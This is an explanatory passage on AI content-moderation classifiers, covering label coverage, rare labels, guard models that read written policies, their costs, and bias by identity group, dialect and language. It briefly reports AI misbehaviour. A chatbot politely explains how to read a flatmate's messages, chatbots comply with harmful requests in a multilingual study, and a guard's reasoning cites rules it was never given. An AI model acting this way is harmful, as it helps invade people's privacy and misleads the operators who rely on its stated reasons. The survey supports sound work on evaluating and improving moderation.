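Label coverage is the share of policy-violating text that falls under at least one of the classifier's labels. Suppose the moderators of a neighbourhood forum removed 400 posts last month, each for breaking one rule. The table shows which rules fall under the label definitions in each of three label sets.

| Rule | Posts removed | Jigsaw's six | OpenAI's thirteen | Llama Guard 4 |
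|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insults | 80 | Yes | Yes | No |
| No hate speech | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No threats | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No private details | 15 | No | No | Yes |
| No false accusations against named people | 30 | No | No | Yes |
| No advertising | 120 | No | No | No |
| Local topics only | 90 | No | No | No |
| No duplicate posts | 50 | No | No | No |
| **Label coverage** | | **24%** | **24%** | **15%** |

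None of the labels cover the last three rules, which account for 260 of the 400 removals, so running all three classifiers would raise coverage to only 35%.

Label coverage limits recall. Leaving aside posts that a classifier flags for the wrong reason:

recall on the whole policy = label coverage × recall on the covered posts

A classifier with Jigsaw's labels that caught 80% of the insults, hate speech and threats would catch 19% of what the moderators remove. Catching all of them would raise this to 24%, while a simple filter that caught half of the advertising would add 15 percentage points. However, coverage gives every post equal weight. The forum may care more about five threats than about 120 advertisements, and might want the toxicity classifier for the threats alone.

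Cao and colleagues (2023) studied this gap in *Toxicity Detection Is NOT All You Need*. They compared the rules of three forums with the models available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that many rules had no model to detect violations. They then tested large language models on one forum's rules, and the models performed moderately or poorly on a substantial share of the rules. The researchers also surveyed volunteer moderators about which tools would help.

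The finding about missing models depends on what developers had chosen to build, which for most was classifiers for toxicity and hate. The test of language models is out of date, since current models are much better at following detailed instructions. But a better model doesn't help when the post alone doesn't show whether it breaks a rule. A filter needs earlier posts to recognise a duplicate and information about the facts to recognise a false accusation.

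### Where a polite but dangerous answer falls

The chatbot used no rude words when it cheerfully explained how to read a flatmate's messages. The table compares that reply with an ordinary insult. The entries follow the schemes' definitions, and a real classifier may label either text differently.

| Scheme | "Whoever approved this is a moron" | How to read a flatmate's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Offensive | Neither |
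| OLID | Offensive, aimed at an individual | Not offensive |
| Jigsaw's six | Toxic, insult | No label |
| OpenAI's thirteen | Probably harassment | Illicit |
| Llama Guard 4 | Safe | Privacy or non-violent crime |
| Azure | Perhaps hate, low severity | Safe |
| Qwen3Guard | Controversial or unsafe | Unsafe |

The older schemes cover how people talk to each other, while Llama Guard's hazards cover what a chatbot might help someone do. A forum that replaced Perspective with Llama Guard would therefore have a filter that allows most insults. OpenAI's and Qwen3Guard's categories cover both user-written and model-written text. PolicyLM-1B's list of 23 hazards, which comes from NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset, also covers both, since it includes profanity and harassment as well as fraud and malware.

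A classifier can miss harmful text even when it has a suitable label. Choi and colleagues give the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations." In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user wants help hiding risk. ExpGuard's list includes fraud, but a guard that doesn't detect the financial meaning of "haircuts" may not flag the request. Coverage gaps matter too, since Hu found that several guards miss more harmful text when it falls outside their documented categories.

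### Rare categories

Every additional label divides the training data further. Jigsaw's 2018 competition provided 159,571 labelled comments for training. About 15,300 were toxic, but only 478 (0.3% of all comments) were threats.

Davidson and colleagues' best model had an overall F1 of 0.90, because most of the tweets were offensive and it recognised those well. It did much worse on hate speech, which made up about 6% of the data, with a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.44.

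*opus moderation 3*, which describes a newer, small classifier by a little-known developer, reports results on 20,000 comments the model had not seen.

| Label | F1 |
|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | 4.6% |
| Identity attack | 56.3% |
| Threat | 56.5% |
| Obscene | 66.3% |
| Sexually explicit | 68.5% |
| Toxicity | 70.7% |
| Insult | 70.9% |

The average is 56.3% with severe toxicity included and 64.9% without it. The forum would most like to use severe toxicity to sort its review queue, but that label works worst, and the developer found it unreliable in every model it tested. One likely reason is that the models are trained to predict the share of annotators who chose each label, and few comments strike most annotators as severely toxic rather than merely toxic.

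Rare labels are also hard to test. If 0.3% of the 20,000 comments in a test set are threats, the set contains 60 threats. A classifier that catches 36 of them has a measured recall of 60%, but its true recall could be anywhere from about 48% to 72%.

Developers often make each rare example count more in training. This improves recall at a fixed threshold but ruins calibration. If every threat counts w times as much as any other comment, a text with a true probability p of being a threat gets the score:

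score = w × p ÷ (w × p + 1 − p)

With w = 50, a comment that has a 10% probability of being a threat scores 0.85. An operator who knows w can calculate the probability from the score, but developers don't always publish the weights.

Another remedy is to train on fewer real examples. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a system where one model summarises a post in words, including any images, and a second model decides from the summary whether the post breaks a policy. The second model learned without any real violations and came within 0.2% of the F1 of a version trained on all the data. This is encouraging for rarely broken rules, although testing the system still required real violations.

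### Classifiers that read a policy

A conventional classifier learns its rules from labelled examples, while a policy-reading classifier receives them as a written policy with each text. With the second kind, the neighbourhood forum could forbid advertising by adding a paragraph about it to the policy.

OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. OpenAI had first built an internal version, Safety Reasoner, and trained it by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

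OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what breaks the rules and what doesn't, and four to six short borderline examples. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, though the models can handle about 10,000. The guide advises developers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually" and to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

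The guide's sample policy on spam gives every text two labels, one for what the text contains and one for what it requests. "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" is a request for spam but contains none. The same two labels would cover the polite request for five cruel jokes about a colleague's weight, which most toxicity schemes have no label for. The sample's severity scale is less clear, because its middle levels measure confidence that a text is spam, while its top level is for fraud and other malicious spam. A forum that copied the scale would have trouble placing a text that was only probably fraudulent.

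OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with others OpenAI had at the time. In the internal test, the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the verdict on every policy was right. The paper also gives F1 scores on a public collection that OpenAI released in 2022 and on ToxicChat.

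| Model | All policies right | 2022 collection | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% figure may reflect much higher accuracy on individual policies. If each test used ten policies and the errors were independent, it would correspond to 92.6% accuracy per policy. With five policies, it would be 85.7%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each test used, so the column is useful only for comparing the models. Training on policies improved both open models by more than 11 percentage points on this test, but by no more than about 4 on the public ones. OpenAI's own policies and labels may have favoured models it had trained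 for this kind of work. Size made little difference, and on ToxicChat the 20b model was slightly ahead of the 120b one.

OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The forum is unlikely to have that many examples of anything except advertising. A company with a large archive of moderators' decisions may do better with a conventional classifier for insults and a model that reads a written policy for its less common rules.

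DynaGuard, by Hoover and colleagues, is an open guard that applies rules written by a developer and can give a verdict either quickly or with reasoning. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UNIGUARD* that such specialised guards do poorly on other kinds of input. They further trained the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which was made for prompts and responses, on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions. Its F1 rose by 18 points on DynaBench, DynaGuard's accompanying test, and by 61 points on another test of written policies. Every public guard they tested had a calibration error above 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar format, so an operator who sends only a guard's uncertain verdicts to moderators should check again that its confidence is reliable after changing how the policy is presented.

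### Cheaper policy readers

Reasoning takes time and money. Vercel's *GPT OSS Safeguard 120B* lists a price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. If a policy has 500 tokens, a comment has 50, and the model writes 300 tokens per comment, checking a million comments would cost about $260, most of it for the reasoning. Checking the 375 million tweets posted on one day in 2022 would cost about $98,000. This would fall to about $4,900 if a small classifier first picked out the 5% most likely to break a rule. OpenAI uses small classifiers this way, but safety reasoning still took up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches as of October 2025.

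Decision models avoid most of this overhead because they return a score for each answer on a list instead of generating text. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduced PolicyLM-1.7B on 6 October 2026. The model reads an operator's policy and scores several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat. A Ukrainian news report, *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026), reports a time of under 50 milliseconds per message. Neither source gives accuracy figures.

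Other small models compete with it. *CoPE* (2025) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that reads a policy and takes less than 200 milliseconds on one data-centre graphics card. Zentropi, which makes its successor, announced in *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) that the new model answers many policy questions in one pass at a roughly constant cost. According to OpenAI's guide, each added policy makes gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts slightly less accurate.

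Scores also let an operator set a threshold. Mozilla.ai's documentation, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, leaves the score field empty for OpenAI's models because they return a verdict rather than a calibrated probability. With such a model, the forum could not choose to remove posts only at 75% confidence or higher. FriendliAI hosts a 3-billion-parameter model that gives both a yes-or-no answer and a continuous score.

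### Does the policy decide the verdict?

A policy reader is flexible only if its verdict changes when the policy does. Baseten warns on its page that PolicyLM-1B decides mostly from the text and not from a close reading of each clause, so editing one rule won't reliably change the result. For example, the forum might add a sentence allowing friendly swearing and find that the filter still removes "You lucky bastard, congratulations!" Baseten advises operators to put the decisive clause first and to send flagged texts to a person or a stronger model. PolicyLM-1.7B is newer and larger and may follow single clauses better.

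The direct way to test whether a guard follows its policy is to keep the text the same and change the rule. *Railz*, which describes a guard with 0.6 billion parameters, reports that the guard's verdict changed correctly in 75% of such pairs. A model that ignored the policy would score zero, because it would give the same verdict both times. An error rate of 25% would still leave many posts misjudged on a forum that has just changed its rules.

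Testing on unfamiliar policies is weaker evidence, though still useful. *CoPE-B-A4B* used a test that shared no policies or texts with the training data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But a model could do well on a new hate speech policy by applying the concept of hate speech it had already learned. Only testing with a policy that departs from common opinion, or changing one clause of a policy, would reveal this.

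Operators also need to know how much the wording of their policies matters. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only the policy, so any difference in F1 came from the policy. A forum could run the same comparison with two drafts of a rule and a few hundred old posts.

### Who writes the definition

Hartmann and colleagues object that with these tools, whoever writes the policy decides what counts as toxic. The forum's owner could define criticism of the owner as harassment, and the classifier would flag it. Two forums could also both report that 2% of their posts were toxic while using different definitions of toxic. Researchers would lose the common, though flawed, measure that Perspective gave them.

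The older classifiers also relied on a definition that someone had written. Jigsaw wrote the instructions for its labellers, and the forum could neither change them nor see how the labellers had applied them. A written policy is easier to examine because the owner can publish it and number each version. Authors could then cite the exact rule in an appeal. The technology doesn't require owners to do this, so the objection is strongest against forums and companies that keep their policies private.

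The objection also assumes that the model follows the written policy. If it relies mostly on what it learned in training, the company that trained it partly sets the definition, and the policy misdescribes how the filter works. The model's explanations may not correct this. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it received. A forum that pasted this reasoning into a removal notice might cite a rule it doesn't have.

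Many operators will not write their own policy. OpenAI has released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which developers can adapt and translate. If most developers use the text unchanged, one company's definition will apply across many websites, as Jigsaw's did, but people can read and edit this one.

ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026), the announcement of a workshop held with Musubi, raises the problem of a written policy that two reasonable people read differently. For example, "No personal attacks" might or might not forbid "Did anybody at the council even look at a map?" A model given this policy will apply one reading to thousands of posts, and the moderators' disagreement will disappear much as it does in a majority vote.

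Examples can fix a label's meaning more firmly than a rule. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written policy with a library of past cases. The system describes a new post in a standard form, finds the most similar cases and chooses a label by a vote among theirs. Moderators change the policy by relabeling cases, without retraining the model. In the best categories, precision and recall were 86.8% and 90.1% on one collection and 94.5% and 92.3% on another. The people who label the cases therefore decide what each label means. On the forum, moderators could label the map comment once, and the system would treat similar remarks the same way until they relabeled it.

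## Whose text is wrongly removed and whose abuse is missed

A toxicity classifier may give a new member's introduction on a neighbourhood forum, "I'm a gay man and I've just moved to Mill Street," a higher score than the same sentence with "tall" in place of "gay". It learned this from its training data, which can also lead it to miss attacks on other groups.

### How an identity word becomes evidence

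Take an invented training set of 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them toxic.

| Comments | Toxic | Acceptable | How much more common in toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 | – |
| Containing "gay" | 60 | 40 | 6% ÷ 0.44% = 13.5 times |
| Containing "Latino" | 2 | 98 | 0.2% ÷ 1.09% = 0.18 times |

A simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence multiplies the odds of toxicity by 13.5 whenever it finds "gay". If the other words in a sentence give it a 2% probability of being toxic, adding "gay" raises the odds from 1:49 to 13.5:49, a probability of 22%.

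"Latino" has the opposite effect, because few comments in this sample attack Latinos. If the rest of an attack on them has a 60% probability of being toxic, the word cuts the odds from 1.5 to 0.28, or a probability of 22%. The introduction gets the same score, so no threshold can separate it from the attack.

Encoders and language models use context, so they can partly avoid this mistake, but they learn from the same lopsided examples. A classifier that relies on identity words also has little evidence for flagging an attack that contains none, such as "People of that faith don't belong in this town," which doesn't name a religion.

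### Text about a group and text in its dialect

The newcomer's sentence would get a high score because of its topic, whoever wrote it. A classifier can also misjudge a sentence because of its dialect. In African-American English, "She be working Saturdays" means she usually works on Saturdays. The sentence mentions no identity group, but a classifier may rate it more toxic than the standard English version.

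Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported in 2018 that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues say companies rarely publish such a failure and then run a public competition on it. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that African-American English was associated with toxicity in labelled datasets.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) trace these errors to two causes in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. First, much toxic text targets minorities, so the names of minority groups appear in many toxic examples. Second, crowd workers who don't know African-American English mistake it for abuse. More data can correct the first problem if it includes enough ordinary conversation, but it won't correct the second if the same workers label it.

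### Five commercial services on the same texts

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested whether companies that offer moderation services had fixed these known problems. They sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. David Hartmann also led the later review of Perspective.

The four datasets each have roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly open abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen contain more implied hate, which avoids slurs and may not name its target. Each cell shows the false alarm rate, then the miss rate.

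| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8%, 8% | 44%, 20% | 13%, 25% | 7%, 52% |
| OpenAI | 17%, 26% | 41%, 9% | 9%, 53% | 6%, 33% |
| Perspective | 3%, 21% | 42%, 21% | 22%, 55% | 1%, 75% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20%, 28% | 61%, 10% | 32%, 42% | 16%, 64% |
| Google Natural Language | 58%, 2% | 77%, 4% | 50%, 22% | 39%, 36% |

OpenAI's 33% is probably a mistake. The paper also gives OpenAI's accuracy on ToxiGen as 70%, which would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful texts. Perspective's 75% is partly due to the threshold. Perspective had an 83% chance of scoring a random hateful text in ToxiGen above a random harmless one, so it would have caught many more with a lower threshold.

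The services' errors varied by group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts. The services more often missed hate speech against disabled, Asian and Latino people.

These differences could arise because texts about some groups are harder to judge. The researchers therefore ran a second test on about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the identity word, for example "straight" in one and "gay" in the other. Words for LGBTQ people raised the score on every service. "Gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, enough to lift a sentence from 0.5 to above a threshold of 0.7. Words for Latinos usually produced lower scores than "white" did. Such associations could come from datasets like HateXplain, where 85% of the sentences that contained the test's neutral words for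 minorities had a hate speech label.

In a third test, the researchers masked words one at a time to estimate how much each contributed to a wrong classification. They then read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses and recorded the likely causes. Neutral sentences that mentioned an identity accounted for 15% to 27% of the causes of false alarms on four of the services and 6% on Perspective. Counterspeech accounted for 6% to 9% on all five. Implied hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the causes of misses. Cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" also often helped a hateful sentence pass. The researchers sometimes agreed with the service rather than the dataset's label, so the true error rates are probably somewhat lower than the table suggests.

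The audit covers only English and ended just before OpenAI released its current moderation model in September 2024. That model has similar trouble with reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang found that it often gave high harassment and hate scores to posts that community members considered reclaimed uses, and near-zero scores to many derogatory uses of a slur against women. The nine systems they tested agreed with community members most on that slur and least on one that Black communities have reclaimed, on which nearly every system did worse than chance.

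Which text is wrongly removed or missed depends as much on the service as on any general tendency. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups through seven systems, and identical sentences received very different scores. The Annenberg School for Communication, where they work, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service flagged a slur even in a sentence that called the group "great people", while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. Either approach is defensible for a toxicity filter, but a forum that switches systems will unintentionally change which posts it removes.

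### What a model loses

If the forum wrongly removes the newcomer's introduction, he may not try again. A filter on a chatbot's replies instead limits what users can read about a group, or write about it with the chatbot's help. Xu and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

Filtering the training data can do more lasting damage. Two studies measured its effects on different groups. They used perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of a text get worse, and loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The first four rows are from Xu and colleagues, who used GPT-2, and the last two are from Welbl and colleagues.

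| Method | What it acts on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on non-toxic comments | Training data | Perplexity rose more for African-American English and texts that mention minorities |
| Steering with a toxicity classifier (PPLM) | The model as it writes | Perplexity rose 2.1-fold on ordinary tweets and 4.3-fold on tweets that mention minorities |
| Steering with a second language model (GeDi) | The model as it writes | At full strength, perplexity on African-American English was almost 400 times that on white-aligned English, up from 3 times |
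| Keeping the least toxic of ten drafts | Output | Raters saw a larger drop in quality after prompts in African-American English |
| Removing web pages that score as toxic | Training data | Loss rose most for texts about women and minorities and for African-American English |
| Keeping the least toxic of several drafts | Output | Loss rose by 0.09 to 0.13 for every group |

Before Welbl and colleagues filtered the training data, their model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it predicted the sentences about female actors less well than those about male actors. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase in loss afterwards. Even before filtering, African-American English made up only 0.07% of the training documents.

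The last row shows small, equal increases in loss across groups when the output is filtered. These don't rule out bias, because loss hardly changes even when an output filter blocks nearly everything on one subject.

Xu and colleagues' human evaluation is better evidence about output filters. They took 50 tweets in each dialect, had the models continue the first half of each, and asked three people to compare every continuation with one from the unmodified model. After prompts in African-American English, all four methods produced text that strayed further from the topic. An output filter leaves the model's knowledge of the dialect intact, but still tends to select drafts that move away from that dialect. An operator could repair this damage by replacing the classifier, but would have to retrain the model to repair damage from a training filter.

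A biased classifier can also distort measurements of a model's toxicity. Welbl and colleagues prompted models with tweets in African-American English and white-aligned English. For the unfiltered model, the chance that Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic was 72% after African-American English and 59% after white-aligned English. For the model with filtered training data, it was 22% and 14%. Human raters found no clear difference between the dialects for either model, so Perspective probably exaggerated the difference, though the raters judged only 100 texts for each dialect and model.

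### One study of both kinds of text

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, compared how five services treat short posts and the longer texts people might write with a chatbot. They used about 544,000 posts and comments and 24,000 longer texts, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. People wrote those summaries, so the study doesn't show how filters treat text written by models.

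For each of nine groups, the researchers calculated:

suppression ratio = false alarm rate for texts about the group ÷ false alarm rate for all texts

The table gives the group with the highest ratio. The figures for Perspective and Google compare median scores on acceptable texts, because the researchers had no yes-or-no flags from those services.

| Service | Posts and comments | Longer texts |
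|---|---|---|
| Perspective | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| Google | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 | Non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
| OpenAI | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
| Claude with a moderation prompt | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

A classifier can have a high ratio but a modest error rate. OpenAI's overall false alarm rate on the longer texts was 3%, so its ratio of 5.05 means it wrongly flagged about 15% of the texts about men. Claude's ratio was lower, but it wrongly flagged 25% of those texts. One of Claude's figures for posts must be wrong, because the paper gives an overall false alarm rate of 60%, and 1.97 times that is more than 100%. Google's ratio of 3.58 is also less serious than it looks, because the service has a label for religion and belief, and a text about Islam should score high on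 it.

Film plots about men were wrongly flagged most often, possibly because they contain more violence. Violence was the most common theme when the researchers read a sample of false alarms on the longer texts. For most services, politics was the most common theme in false alarms on posts and comments.

The reasons for flags also differed by group. The services tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about gay and straight people as sexual, and texts about non-Christian religions as hateful. A single toxicity score would hide these differences. An operator with separate category scores could raise the self-harm threshold if its users often write about disability, but it would then miss more texts that do encourage self-harm.

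### The same insult in another language

Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, according to a 2021 study that Hartmann and colleagues cite in their review. A forum with a threshold of 0.7 would remove the English insult and publish the Hindi one. Perspective also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so German speakers would lose more acceptable posts at the same threshold.

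Newer guards have similar gaps. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built for African languages, reports that every family of models scored highest in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 97% in English, which is a poor guide to its performance in languages with less training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual guard, suggests that a guard may never have been trained to tell safe from unsafe text in other languages, even if it can otherwise process them well.

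Chatbots' refusals vary less regularly across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 chatbot configurations with harmful requests in ten languages. GPT models often gave the most unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 configurations, including all 16 that used Grok, did worst in English. Grok complied with 22% of the English requests and 12% of the Bengali ones, and it rarely misunderstood the Bengali. The study didn't test filters, but it suggests that operators should measure which languages need the most filtering instead of assuming that English needs the least.

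Translated test sets make gaps between languages harder to measure. Zhang and colleagues found that a few severe mistranslations produced some of the largest apparent gaps. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that translation also loses expressions whose meaning depends on the culture. They wrote their test directly in each language and used local regulations as the rules. Native speakers who checked a sample agreed with the labels 82% of the time, so labels can be disputed even when nothing is translated.

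### Balancing the training data

Adding 532 acceptable comments that contain "gay" to the invented training set would put the word in 6% of toxic comments and 6% of acceptable ones, so it would no longer count as evidence of toxicity.

OpenAI did something similar by training its moderation model on template sentences with different identity words. When Proebsting and colleagues tested the model on such templates, it raised no false alarms for six of the nine groups and very few for non-Christian religions. But the suppression ratio was 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. On ordinary posts and comments, the ratio for non-Christian religions was 2.19, compared with 0.1 on the templates. The method seems to work best on sentences like those in the training data.

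Balancing also requires a list of words, and people keep inventing new names for the groups they attack. Hartmann and colleagues' audit found that services often missed hate speech that used an unfamiliar name for its target. Balancing can't correct wrong labels either. To address those, Sap and colleagues proposed telling labellers a tweet's dialect and its author's likely race.

### Telling the filter who is speaking

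Hartmann and colleagues recommend that any successor to Perspective accept information about the speaker and the target, and report when that information is missing instead of scoring the text as if context didn't matter. This could help separate reclaimed slurs and counterspeech from attacks.

The evidence so far is about giving models definitions. Chance and Chang gave models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory uses, which improved the results of GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation model but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's model beat that, and only with the definitions. The definitions changed how the models worded their reasons more than what they decided. Knowing the author's identity might help more, but the study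 didn't test this.

The main objection to giving a classifier the author's identity is privacy. A forum would have to record which members are gay or Black, and a leak could do them more harm than a wrongly removed post. Members could also lie about their identity. A forum can avoid both problems by sending posts with possibly reclaimed slurs to a moderator who knows the community.

A chatbot doesn't belong to a social group, so Welbl and colleagues didn't give their raters information about race or dialect, and they consider it unsafe for a model to use reclaimed slurs, with possible exceptions. One exception might be helping a user write a post in the user's own voice.

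### Setting separate thresholds

If Hindi insults score lower than English ones, a forum can set a lower threshold for Hindi. It usually knows which language a post is in, and a few hundred labelled posts would show roughly where the threshold should be. But a lower threshold can't help much if the classifier also often scores harmless Hindi posts above abusive ones.

Separate thresholds for identity groups are harder to justify. If the forum raised the threshold for posts that contain "gay", it would keep more introductions like the newcomer's, but also more attacks on gay people, since most of those contain the word too.

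Adjusting thresholds also usually can't equalise both kinds of error across groups. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, the Microsoft service ranked a hateful text above a harmless one 73% of the time on a mix of Civil Comments that included many texts about women, and 58% of the time on a similar mix with texts about Black people. With a gap that large, if the forum equalised the false alarm rates for the two groups, it would miss a larger share of attacks on Black people than on women. If it equalised the miss rates, it would remove a larger share of harmless posts about Black people.

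### Reporting errors by group

Reporting error rates separately for each group and language shows developers what to fix, though it doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions. Jigsaw published its failures early, and Perspective later had some of the smallest suppression ratios in Proebsting and colleagues' study. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that publishing the failures led to the improvement. The study counted only false alarms. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, so a report that left out misses would have made it look much fairer than it was.

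Error rates for small groups are as uncertain as those for rare labels, because both are estimated from few examples. A forum may see only a handful of attacks on disabled people in a year.

Group error rates also depend on the labels. If labellers mistook a tweet in African-American English for abuse, a classifier that repeats the mistake counts as correct, and its false alarm rate for the dialect looks lower than it is. A word-swapping test avoids this problem because it needs no labels. The forum could take 100 ordinary introductions, replace "tall" with "gay", "Muslim" or "disabled", and check how much the classifier's scores change.
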